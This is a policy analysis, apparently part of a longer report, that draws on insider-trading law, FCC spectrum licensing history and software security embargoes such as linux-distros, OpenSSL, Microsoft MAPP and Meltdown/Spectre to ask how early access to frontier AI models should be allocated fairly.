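Insider-trading law is more directly useful than Regulation FD because it applies to individuals wherever they work. It bars a company's staff from trading its shares while they know something material that the public does not. It also bars outsiders from trading on information in breach of a duty to its source, which lawyers call misappropriation. An engineer at a list member owes such a duty if they have promised to keep a model's release secret. Under an SEC rule from 2000, prosecutors generally need to show only that the trader was aware of the information when trading, not that it motivated the trade.

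Shares in CrowdStrike and other security companies fell in March on the first news of Claude Mythos. This illustrates a legal difficulty, because the secret belonged to Anthropic and not to the companies whose shares fell.

The SEC has won a case of roughly this kind. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy the company. He then bought options on Incyte, another drug company whose shares were likely to rise on the news. A jury found him liable in 2024, and he appealed. Medivation's own policy helped the SEC because it barred staff from using inside information about Medivation to trade in any other listed company, according to BCLP's *Post-Panuwat, Have You Reviewed and Updated Your Insider Trading*. The legal directory Best Lawyers advises companies to consider limiting trades in businesses that are "economically linked" to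 them.

Some policies are narrower. Most stop employees from trading another company's securities while they hold inside information about that company, according to Goodwin's *Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies* (2026). A defence lawyer could argue that Anthropic's release date is information about Anthropic rather than CrowdStrike. A developer could prevent this argument by making list members promise not to trade any securities on what they learn.

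In 2026, prosecutors extended similar theories to prediction markets, where people bet on events. On 27 May they charged a Google software engineer who had allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Akin's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* explains that the bets were on whom Google would name as the most searched people of 2025. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, and concludes that the government's theory covers corporate secrets as well as official ones. The charges are still allegations, and they concern search statistics, but the launch date of a Gemini model would be a similar kind of confidential business information.

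People have already placed suspicious bets on AI releases. Hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts placed more than $309,000 in coordinated trades, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). This doesn't show who the bettors were or what they knew. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets but has not said which bets were involved, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

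The 2026 guidance from law firms covers company secrets in general, not early-access lists. In March, Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* (2026) warned listed companies that people were trading contracts on mergers, sales and subscriber numbers. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) added that employees outside the financial sector could also face civil and criminal liability, and that employers should cover such bets in their policies. A hospital or water company on an early-access list may never have needed such a policy.

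For officials, the main law is the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012, or STOCK Act. It confirms that insider-trading law applies to members of Congress, their staff and employees of the executive branch, including the president. All of them owe a duty of trust to the government and the public over nonpublic information they learn through their positions. An official who knew that the administration would clear GPT-5.6 on 8 July could not lawfully have bought shares that were likely to rise on the news, or tipped off a friend who then bought them. Commodities law similarly bans officials from using such information to trade futures and related contracts. In April, the law firm Sidley reports, prosecutors also charged an Army service member accused of using classified information about a planned operation to place bets.

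The STOCK Act also requires members of Congress and senior officials to report most securities trades above $1,000 within 45 days, and the reports are public. A researcher could compare the reports with the dates on which the government cleared each model. The comparison would miss lower-ranking staff who know the same dates, because they usually file no public reports.

Securities law doesn't stop an official from helping a company that has no interest in trading shares, for example by privately telling a vendor that its rival must wait another month. Federal ethics rules forbid executive-branch employees from using nonpublic information for anyone's private benefit, but the usual penalty is workplace discipline, and the rival would first have to find out about the conversation.

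## What does the allocation of spectrum and other licences show?

Securities law can punish people who trade on news of an early-access list, but radio licensing offers more guidance on who should be on the list. Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so the US government has chosen between rival applicants since the 1920s. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over this job in 1934, has tried hearings, lotteries and auctions, and for a few years it also rewarded inventors with licences. Hearings gave officials too much discretion, and lotteries attracted speculators. Auctions worked well for mobile phones, but they would be a poor way to choose who gets early access to repair hospital software.

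### Choosing by hearing

The Radio Act of 1927 required regulators to award licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". When several companies wanted the same frequency, the FCC held a comparative hearing, where each argued that it would serve the public best.

In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had to hear competing applicants before choosing between them. Fetzer and Ashbacker had submitted applications that could not both succeed. The FCC gave Fetzer its licence without a hearing and offered Ashbacker a hearing later. The Court held that this deprived Ashbacker of the hearing the law promised, because in practice a newcomer would find it very hard to displace an established station.

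Delay would do even more harm to a company seeking early access to an AI model. If officials admit one security vendor on the first day of a two-week head start and promise to consider its rival in the third week, the rival's application will be worthless by then. Unlike the FCC, however, officials can often admit both.

The FCC told Congress in 1997 that hearings had taken an average of 720 days from application to award, compared with 412 days for lotteries and 233 for auctions (Gregson, *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*). The FCC was promoting auctions and asking for more powers at the time. It had also used the three methods in different periods, so the method may not explain all of the difference. But even the auction average is more than ten times as long as the head start that Google's first users had with Gemini 4 Carbon.

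The criteria were also vague. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, reports critics' complaints that the FCC often chose between acceptable applicants because of trivial differences or political favouritism. It also points out that officials could not know enough about consumers and technology to identify the best user of a frequency.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that frequencies were scarce in the same way as land or labour, and that the government could instead define the right to use one and sell it. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) credits Coase's article with redefining the debate about broadcasting. A student, Leo Herzel, had already suggested the idea in 1951, and an FCC chief economist had dismissed it as the sort of thing with which economists "amuse themselves". Coase thought officials had rejected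 pricing only because "the possibility of using it has never been seriously faced".

In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett (1998) disagreed with Coase about why licences were free. Congress and successive administrations had repeatedly considered charging for them since the 1920s, so they can hardly have overlooked the idea. Hazlett argued that free licences suited both stations and politicians. Stations were protected from new competitors, and one estimate attributed about 80 per cent of the profits of the main television stations to their licences. Politicians gained influence over what stations broadcast. The constitution prevented them from giving direct orders, but they could drop hints, known as "regulation by raised eyebrow", and a station that had received its licence as a favour would respond.

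This theory explains why Congress allowed auctions of mobile phone licences in 1993 but not of radio and television licences, where politicians had more to lose. It explains less well why the FCC adopted rules for auctioning commercial broadcast licences in its order *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998). Hazlett had also long supported auctions.

An early-access list could give officials the same kind of influence. Radio stations had to renew their licences every few years, but a security vendor may need approval for every new model. If the criteria are vague, the vendor has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who apply them.

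### The Johnson family's radio station

The best-known accusation of favouritism at the FCC concerns KTBC, a radio station in Austin, Texas. Lady Bird Johnson bought it in 1943 for $17,500, according to Broadcast Pioneers' *Lady Bird Johnson & Frank Ford*. Her husband Lyndon, the future president, was then a congressman. The FCC had to approve the transfer of the licence, and it had as much discretion over that decision as it had when choosing between applicants at a hearing.

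Slate's *The Honest Graft of Lady Bird Johnson* (2007) summarises the evidence collected by Lyndon Johnson's biographer Robert Caro. KTBC's previous owners had suffered five years of delays and unfavourable rulings. Soon after the sale, the FCC let the station broadcast around the clock instead of only in daylight and move to a much better frequency. In 1945 it allowed the station to increase its power fivefold, so that listeners in 63 counties could hear it. By 1948 Johnson was telling friends he was a millionaire.

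There is also good evidence that the Johnsons had contact with the FCC. Lyndon Johnson had helped save the commission from abolition in 1943, telephoned one of its officials about getting a station, and met Commissioner Clifford Durr socially. Lady Bird Johnson herself approached Durr about KTBC.

The claim that these contacts caused the favourable rulings is an inference. Durr said Lyndon Johnson had never mentioned the application to him. Thomas Corcoran, a political fixer who helped with it, said that FCC staff did not need such things spelled out. If Corcoran was right, an incriminating letter may never have existed. KTBC's manager gave a more innocent account in an interview held by the LBJ Presidential Library (1970), saying that Mrs Johnson had money from a trust and her husband thought broadcasting was a good investment. Both accounts could be true. To test Caro's conclusion, a historian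 would need to know how the FCC treated similar requests from stations without a friend in Congress.

The comparison is easier to make for CBS, which agreed to supply KTBC with programmes after repeatedly refusing another Austin station, KNOW. It had refused KNOW because people in Austin could already hear CBS's San Antonio affiliate. Frank Stanton, who approved KTBC's request and later became president of CBS, explained in Columbia University's *Frank Stanton* that the network's signal inside Austin was weak. That was a sensible reason to add a station, but it should have applied to KNOW as well.

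Something similar happened in Waco in 1954, when Johnson led the Democrats in the Senate. According to Time's *The Presidency*, CBS had been negotiating with a new television station there but gave its contract to a struggling one that the Johnsons had just bought. ABC soon did the same. Johnson need not have threatened either network, since both depended on regulators whom Congress oversaw. A developer might likewise offer early access to a company with friends in government without any official asking for it.

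The family's Austin television licence is a weaker case. The FCC gave the city only one channel in the more desirable VHF band, and only the Johnsons applied for it. William Ray, a former FCC official, wrote that nobody else applied because competing with the Johnsons would have been a waste of money. Stanton denied any influence. In an interview published by Columbia University (2006), he said that FCC staff had assigned the channel and that television was then too expensive to attract many applicants. Stanton was Johnson's friend and business partner, but his explanation is plausible.

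If Ray was right, however, even a complete list of refusals would not have revealed the favouritism, because the companies that expected to lose never applied. An investigator looking at an early-access list would have to ask eligible companies why they had not applied.

### Choosing by lot

In the early 1980s the FCC had to award two licences for mobile telephone networks in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets, then switched to lotteries with the permission of Congress. Supporters of the lotteries argued that it did not matter much which company won as long as every entrant was qualified.

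The FCC required applicants to show that they had the money and expertise to build a network, and it allowed each citizen to enter only once per market. But businesses known as application mills began selling the necessary engineering plans and financial documents to people who had never run a telephone company. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for every licence awarded by lot. Hazlett cites an estimate that entrants spent between $500 million and $1 billion, which works out at $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

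So many people entered because the expected gain far exceeded the cost of applying. If a winner could sell a licence for $10 million, each of 280 entrants had an expected gain of about $36,000, compared with $2,500 for the paperwork. Many winners did sell quickly, and some made tens of millions of dollars. Telephone companies then had to buy the licences they wanted one by one.

The lotteries prevented favouritism, because an official could not help a friend win a random draw. They were also quicker than hearings, though processing so many applications used up much of the time the FCC had hoped to save. An article by FCC staff published by the Cato Institute cites a study that put the cost of America's late start in mobile telephony at more than $86 billion. Much of that delay came while the FCC was still deciding how to make room for the service, before it chose any licence holders, so a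 faster lottery would have avoided only part of the loss.

If a government asked early-access applicants for a security plan, it might have the same trouble with application mills, particularly now that an AI model can write a convincing plan in minutes. Evidence of a company's past work, such as a record of publishing fixes for software that other people use, would be harder to fake.

### Choosing by auction

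Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. It offered ten national paging licences at once and took bids on all of them until nobody would go higher. A company that wanted several licences could see what the set would cost, and switch to a cheaper licence if the price of its first choice rose too far. After 47 rounds over five days, the licences sold for $617 million. Each of the five largest went for $80 million, which suggests that the bidding produced a consistent market price.

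Applicants at a hearing could exaggerate their plans with little penalty, but a bidder who exaggerated the value of a licence had to pay for it. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, add that winning bids went to the Treasury, whereas companies at a hearing spent money on lawyers and engineers to improve their chances, and the losers got nothing for it. By February 2001, the FCC had raised over $32 billion from 32 auctions. Kwerel and Strack worked for the FCC and were defending its policy, but the Congressional Budget Office also concluded that auctions had probably cost companies and the government less than the other methods.

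| Method | Average time to award | What applicants spent | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearings | 720 days | Fees for lawyers, engineers and lobbyists | None, apart from any application fees |
| Lotteries | 412 days | $500 million to $1 billion on mobile telephone applications | None from the draw |
| Auctions | 233 days | Mostly the winning bids | Over $32 billion by February 2001 |

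An auction shows what a licence is worth only if bidders have to pay what they bid. In a sale that ended in May 1996, the FCC reserved 493 mobile licences for small businesses and companies owned by women or members of minority groups. Winners could pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. They bid $10.2 billion, or about $1.35 per person for each megahertz of spectrum, compared with $0.51 in an earlier auction open to large companies. Bazelon and colleagues estimate that the easy credit explained between a third and two thirds of the difference. Stronger competition probably explained much of the rest.

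Critics said the terms had encouraged uninformed bidders to gamble that licence prices would rise before the main payments fell due. Two winners defaulted immediately, and the second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, soon sought bankruptcy protection, owing the government more than $1 billion. The FCC suspended instalment payments for later auctions.

### Large companies behind small ones

The FCC continued to help small companies with bidding credits, which are discounts on winning bids. In an auction that ended in January 2015, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless won licences with bids totalling about $13.3 billion. Both claimed the 25 per cent discount for very small businesses, worth about $3.3 billion in total. But DISH Network, a satellite television company with annual revenue of around $14 billion, held an 85 per cent interest in each and had supplied most of their money.

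In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH effectively controlled both companies, so it refused them the credits. A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that the FCC could reasonably reach this conclusion, but told the FCC to give the companies a chance to change their contracts. The companies loosened their ties to DISH, but the FCC refused them again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. The government therefore kept the $3.3 billion, after a seven-year dispute. The companies had also defaulted on some of their bids, and those licences went back to the FCC.

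The case casts doubt on the usual statistics about small companies. The FCC reported in 1997 that 484 of its 608 winning bidders were small businesses or belonged to other favoured groups, but that count does not show who financed those bidders or who would benefit from their licences.

Places reserved for small vendors on an early-access list would need a similar check. Suppose a government sets aside ten places for companies that protect rural hospitals. A large security vendor that has failed to get in could finance a new company with two hospital customers, staff it with engineers and receive everything it learns from the model. Officials would have to look at the applicant's size, funding and contracts, and at who would receive its results.

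### Rewarding pioneers

In the early 1990s the FCC promised licences to companies whose inventions had helped create a new service, a policy it called the pioneer's preference. Three companies received mobile licences for New York, Los Angeles and Washington without competing for them.

The FCC at first intended to give these licences away. At a congressional hearing, *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994), one speaker said that together they could be worth at least $500 million and perhaps more than $2 billion. In August 1994 the FCC decided to charge the pioneers 90 per cent of the market value, and Congress later set the figure at 85 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the pioneers would have saved $50 million to $200 million on licences worth $500 million to $2 billion.

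Officials could work out the price because the FCC auctioned a second, similar licence in each city. Early access to an AI model has no comparable price, so a government that used it as a reward would not know how much it was giving away.

A developer or government might still be tempted to offer early access as a reward to companies that had invented a good security tool or helped to test an earlier model. Some of these companies would be admitted anyway, because they could use the model to protect many people. For the others, a cash prize would be a better reward, since everyone could see how large it was and it would not give them a lead over their competitors.

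### India moves a deadline

In September 2007, India's telecommunications department said it would accept applications for new mobile licences until 1 October. It planned to award them first come, first served, at a price set in 2001, when the market was far smaller. On 10 January 2008 it announced that it would consider only companies that had applied by 25 September. That afternoon it gave the remaining applicants less than an hour's notice to collect their offers, and it gave priority to those that met the conditions first, rather than those that had applied first. India's national auditor later found that some applicants had arranged their bank drafts before the announcement.

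In February 2012, India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences awarded under this process. The court held that the changed date was arbitrary and concluded that officials had arranged events to favour applicants who knew about the changes in advance.

Estimates of how much money the government lost differ widely. The auditor's highest estimate was 1.76 trillion rupees, or about $39 billion at the time, but it relied on prices from a 2010 auction of spectrum for faster services. Criminal investigators used a figure of about 310 billion rupees. In December 2017 a trial court acquitted the former telecommunications minister, Andimuthu Raja, and all the other defendants because the prosecution had not proved its case. The investigators appealed.

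The two courts answered different questions. The Supreme Court could cancel the licences simply by finding the process arbitrary, and the department's own announcements showed that the date had changed. Prosecutors had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt to convict the minister. Published dates are therefore useful even when corruption cannot be proved, because anyone can check whether officials kept to them.

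The remedy was expensive, however, because some companies had spent four years building networks and signing up customers before they lost their licences. The same remedy for an early-access list would usually come too late to help anyone, since the head start would be long over and a court cannot take back what a company has learned from a model.

### Could a government auction early access?

An auction would be fast and would give officials little chance to favour their friends. It would also give the places to the companies that expected to make the most money from them.

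Suppose three companies bid for the last place on a list. Two are the security vendors from the earlier illustration, and each would make about $2.8 million more profit if it got in than if its rival did. The third makes software that controls pumps in 500 water plants. It has few competitors, so early access would save it only about $200,000 in emergency repairs. But an attack on its customers would cost the public $50 million, and early access would reduce the chance of one from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, so the public would gain $10 million on average if this company won. Because the company would not receive that $10 million, it could not put the money towards its bid, and one of the vendors would easily outbid it.

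The vendor would be paying in large part to exclude its rival, so an auction would raise the most money by selling places of little value to the public.

Bazelon and colleagues list externalities, such as benefits to people outside a transaction, among the reasons markets can fail to put spectrum to its best use. Congress allowed for this by exempting several kinds of licence from auctions, including those for police and fire service radio systems. Early access to a model for finding software flaws has more in common with those systems than with commercial mobile phones.

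A government could give the pump company a bidding credit, but to set the credit correctly, officials would have to estimate how much the public would gain from admitting the company. If they can make that estimate, they can choose the company directly. The credit would also give large vendors a reason to set up small companies that qualify for it, as in the DISH case.

Auctions could also affect how officials design the list. Bazelon and colleagues warned that the government might hold back spectrum to keep prices high. If it auctioned early access, it could raise more money by offering fewer places or a longer head start, but either would leave more of the public's software unrepaired.

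### Or draw lots?

A lottery among all applicants would be impartial but would ignore need. If 1,000 companies applied for 200 places, and 20 of the applicants maintained the most important software, on average only four of those 20 would get in. Free entry would also attract speculators, as it did with mobile licences.

A lottery would work better for the last few places, after officials had admitted the companies whose software was clearly the most important. Suppose 60 regional security vendors meet the same conditions and protect similar numbers of people, but the developer can supervise only 30 more users. Officials would have no good reason to prefer one vendor over another, so their choice would probably depend on whom they knew. A lottery would be fairer, and vendors would have nothing to lobby for once they had qualified.

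It would also produce better evidence about what early access is worth. Because chance alone would separate the 30 winners from the 30 losers, researchers could compare how many contracts each group won over the following year. They could detect only a large difference from a single draw, but could detect smaller ones if the draw were repeated for later models.

### Rules worth copying

A two-week head start is too short to decide who is eligible, so if a government wants to compare applicants properly, it has to do so before the developer has a model ready to release. It could keep a register of approved companies for later models and check each company again every year or whenever it changed hands.

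The criteria should be specific enough for two officials to reach the same answer independently. "Promotes secure innovation" is too vague, as "public interest" was. The number of hospitals that run a company's software would work, provided officials could confirm the figure with some of the hospitals. However, fixed criteria can exclude an important company that nobody had thought of when writing them. Reserving a few places for exceptional cases would help, as long as officials had to record why they used each one.

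A published closing date would let officials consider all applications together, as the Supreme Court required in the Ashbacker case, instead of favouring whoever heard about the list first. Officials could save any change to the date or the criteria for the next round. An urgent security problem, such as a leak, might justify suspending everyone's access without waiting for the next round.

Resale of early access should be restricted more tightly than resale of spectrum licences was. Kwerel and Strack opposed a ban on reselling licences, because a sale can correct a poor initial choice by moving a licence to a company that will use it better. With early access, the highest offer would come from the company with the most to gain commercially, so resale would cause the same problem as an auction. Every transfer would also create another opportunity for the model to leak. A member that no longer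 needs its place should therefore have to give it back, and a company that buys a member should have to apply again.

Such a ban should not stop a security vendor from using the model to scan a hospital's software for a fee. The hospital gets protection it could not provide for itself, and the model stays with a company that officials have checked. But the vendor still profits from its place on the list. Kwerel and Strack warned that banning resale of a licence would merely hide the windfall. The same would be true here if none of the vendor's competitors had access and it could charge whatever it liked. Admitting a second vendor that served the same hospitals would do more than the ban to keep the price down.

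## How do software security embargoes decide who is told first?

In software security, volunteers and companies have for decades run their own lists of who learns about a flaw early, without a regulator like the FCC to choose between companies. Direct competitors are often on the same list. The lists rely on an embargo, an agreed period in which only chosen people know about a flaw while somebody prepares a fix. They are the nearest working precedent for deciding who gets early access to frontier AI models. Some treat rivals fairly, mainly by limiting what members can do with early information. But in the Meltdown and Spectre embargo of 2017, the largest cloud companies had about six months to prepare, and many smaller ones had none.

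### From report to publication

*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), given to US senators, describes how an embargo normally works. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor or to a coordinator. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. On an agreed date, the vendor releases the fix and describes the flaw publicly.

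Manion considered this "largely a solved problem" when it involves one researcher and one vendor. It is much harder when other companies have built the flawed code into their own products, because a vendor that publishes as soon as its own fix is ready exposes those companies' customers. Manion advised following the supply chain. The coordinator first tells whoever wrote the code, then the companies that use it in their products, and occasionally large service providers or operators of critical infrastructure. A company that tends to publish early may be told late or not at all.

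Manion called fairness "desirable but difficult to achieve". A coordinator almost always misses somebody, or makes a vendor with a finished fix wait for a slower vendor.

### Applying in public to join a private list

Many organisations package the free operating system Linux in their own versions, called distributions. These share most of their code, so a flaw in one usually affects others. Researchers can warn the distributions' security teams all at once through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall, the security project that hosts the list, sets out its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

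Openwall has nine criteria for membership of its list, and most depend on what an applicant would do with early notice. A distribution needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. If a distribution takes much longer than that, an extra week of notice does its users little good. It must have users outside its own organisation, and it normally can't be a copy of another distribution, because a copy has to wait for the original's fix anyway. Members also have to help run the list.

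The last criterion leaves more room for favouritism because it requires someone to vouch for the applicant, either a current member or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on Openwall's public security list. A good distribution whose staff know no such person might struggle to get in. But applicants make their case on the public list, where anyone can object or point out that Openwall admitted a similar distribution. Openwall (2017) also invited comments on the criteria themselves.

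List members can use the early information only to prepare a fix for their users, and can share it only with colleagues who need it for that work. They can't warn customers or release the fix early, even without explaining what it does. The one exception, for extreme cases, lets a member discreetly protect the systems its users' security most depends on. Rival members can therefore both have a fix ready on publication day, but neither can sell its customers earlier protection. A distribution outside the list still starts work on its fix later than members do.

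Openwall accepts embargoes of up to 14 days and prefers less than seven. Between January and October 2026, its list received 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days (Openwall, 2026). At least one embargo exceeded the maximum in nine of those ten months, though in four of the nine the longest ran over by less than a day. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days and concerned a report that the public announcement called "AI slop". Openwall evidently does not enforce its limit strictly, but outsiders can see every breach because it publishes the actual embargo times.

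### OpenSSL and its paying customers

OpenSSL is a free cryptography library that many websites and operating systems use to protect their connections. Under its *Security Policy*, the project usually sends selected organisations details and patches for all but minor flaws two weeks before release. These organisations include makers of general-purpose operating systems on Openwall's list, and open-source projects derived from OpenSSL that have many users and share their own warnings in return. OpenSSL can drop an organisation that leaks the information or adds nothing useful over time.

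About a week before it releases a security update, OpenSSL tells everyone the date, the time and how serious the flaws are, but gives no details. A hospital that isn't on the list for early details can still arrange for staff to install the update on the evening it comes out.

In 2014, OpenSSL also had two rules to keep early notice from becoming a commercial product. "You can not pay us to get security patches in advance," the project wrote, as IT World Canada reported. It also barred organisations from using early notice "in marketing as a competitive advantage", according to The Register (2014). For example, a hosting company could not advertise that its customers were protected a week before everyone else's.

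In 2018, OpenSSL reconsidered whether to sell early notice of security flaws. Its *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018) cites the software maker ISC, which had included early warnings in its support contracts, and acknowledges that this had caused problems and public concern. OpenSSL expected vetting buyers to slow everything down, and doubted that many companies would pay, since serious flaws were rare. In its *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020), OpenSSL warned that telling more people took longer and made a leak more likely.

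OpenSSL's current policy allows it to notify organisations with which it has "a commercial relationship", and no longer includes either of the 2014 rules. There may be good reasons for this, since a paying customer can have many users to protect, and the money can support software that everyone uses for free. But the change shows that, without a regulator, the people who run a list can drop a fairness rule when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders cannot stop them.

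### Microsoft's tiers

Microsoft releases most of its security updates on one Tuesday each month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP, it gives security vendors details in advance so their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the updates. Red Hot Cyber (2025) put MAPP's membership at about 100.

Microsoft admits vendors to its Active Protections Program (MAPP) if they sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, write their own protections and sign a confidentiality agreement. It excludes companies that sell tools for attacking networks, even if customers use the tools to test their own defences. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the conditions as "objective, measurable, and tailored", but also reserves Microsoft's right to decide "in its sole discretion". Vendors can therefore tell from the criteria if they are ineligible, but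 meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee admission.

Members in the lowest tier get six hours' notice, those in the next tier 24 hours, and experienced members five days. A fourth tier, by invitation only, helps Microsoft test its guidance. After each monthly release, members must report on the information they received and the protections they built, and Microsoft can suspend those that don't do enough. The reporting requirement gives members a reason to use early notice well, but the tiers favour established vendors. A newcomer with an excellent product starts with at most a day's notice, while an older rival may get five days.

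| | linux-distros | OpenSSL | Microsoft's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Distributions with a record of prompt fixes | Operating-system makers, related open-source projects and some commercial customers | Security vendors that protect Microsoft's customers |
| Usual notice | Up to 14 days | About two weeks | Six hours to five days, depending on the tier |
| How applications are handled | Openwall processes them after public discussion | OpenSSL decides | Microsoft decides at its sole discretion |
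| Can members advertise early notice? | No specific rule | Not in 2014, but the current policy has no ban | They can advertise their membership |
| After a leak | The member must report and investigate it | OpenSSL may stop notifying the member | Microsoft may suspend or remove the member |

### One proven leak and one suspected leak

In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Code to trigger it appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own work in the code, and other parts carried Microsoft's markers. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it from MAPP. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* describes this as the first breach since the programme began in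 2008.

The evidence from 2025 is weaker. Microsoft told members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attackers trying to exploit them on 7 July. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that some experts thought a member had misused the information. Microsoft would not discuss its investigation. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, claims in *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) that Microsoft's response "appears to confirm" that Beijing was passing members' information to hackers. But Microsoft could have restricted access as a precaution, and the attackers could have found the flaws themselves.

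Microsoft kept the Chinese companies as members but, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), limited access for members in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. Those members now get general information six hours ahead and no sample attack code. Microsoft's public list of partners still includes Alibaba and Baidu.

This was a reasonable response to an unproven leak. The restriction depends on a legal duty that outsiders can check, and the same test can apply to any country. It is still hard on honest Chinese vendors, which can't change their country's law. A government can also exclude a company indirectly. Red Hot Cyber reports that another Chinese firm, Qihoo 360, lost its membership after the United States put it on a trade blacklist.

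### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of modern processors that could let one program read another's passwords or encryption keys. Cloud companies were particularly exposed because their customers' programs run side by side on shared machines. Researchers reported the flaws to chip makers in June 2017. Google's security team Project Zero, one of several groups that found the flaws, set the embargo after consulting the affected companies. It allowed more than its usual 90 days because the repairs were complicated.

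The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. They moved the date up to 3 January after outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like serious processor flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Preparing a patch can therefore reveal a flaw even if every member of the embargo keeps quiet.

*Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, names Microsoft, Amazon, ARM and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among the companies Intel told early about the flaws. A person familiar with Alibaba said it was also told early. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known either. Intel said it had planned to tell the government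 before 9 January. Security researchers worried that Beijing had learned of the flaws through the Chinese companies, but had no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

Smaller cloud companies had to start from nothing. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr set up a shared chat channel to exchange what they learned. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, another cloud company. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce almost immediately that their cloud customers were largely protected. Feinblum's *A Message About Intel Security Findings* (2018) says DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January and finished its repairs on 17 April.

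Early notice would not have prevented all of this delay. Manion listed several bad patches from companies that had known for months, including Microsoft updates that stopped some computers from starting. Joyent and DigitalOcean described extra work rather than lost customers, so their accounts do not show how much the head start was worth in sales.

Telling Amazon first had a safety benefit because one warning protected a very large number of customers. But DigitalOcean needed to protect its customers from the same flaws, and the embargo had no published criteria that the company could have tried to meet.

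### What the Senate hearing established

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2018, chairman John Thune said that of the companies the senators had questioned about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. None had asked CERT/CC for help. Joyce Kim of ARM testified that the company had told some customers within ten days of learning about the flaws but had not told the government, because the problem was so unusual. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Manion thought the government's wait was "probably too long".

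Manion nevertheless considered the embargo "reasonably successful", since rival chip makers had cooperated and major companies had protected many users. He mainly criticized it for going too far to prevent leaks. Because the government had been left out, its emergency response team linked in January to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaw. It later told people to install patches instead.

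Manion also said a company might hesitate to tell a government because the government can be both a customer and a regulator, and because a company that tells one government has to decide which others to tell. Microsoft already gave qualified governments five days' notice of flaws in its own products, but that would not have helped here, because the news came out six days early. Thune wanted the industry to solve the problem without a new law.

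### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each member of a list has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a secret. Each then keeps it with a probability of 0.999. If members behave independently, the chance that all n of them keep it is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Members | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
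| 500 | 39.4% |

A longer embargo raises the risk of a leak in the same way as a larger list. If each member carries a 0.1 per cent risk per week, 500 members for one week are as risky as 50 members for ten weeks. A larger list is therefore easier to justify if the embargo is short, which was also Manion's advice.

The 0.1 per cent figure is invented and may be much too high. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. But many of those cases may have involved only one or two vendors, and CERT/CC cannot count leaks that nobody noticed.

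Members' leaks are probably not independent, because members can share a weakness. Several may use the same email provider or have to obey the same reporting law. In an extreme case, 500 members might form ten groups of 50, with everyone in a group leaking together or not at all. If each group had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1 per cent instead of 39.4 per cent. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a large list when members tend to leak together.

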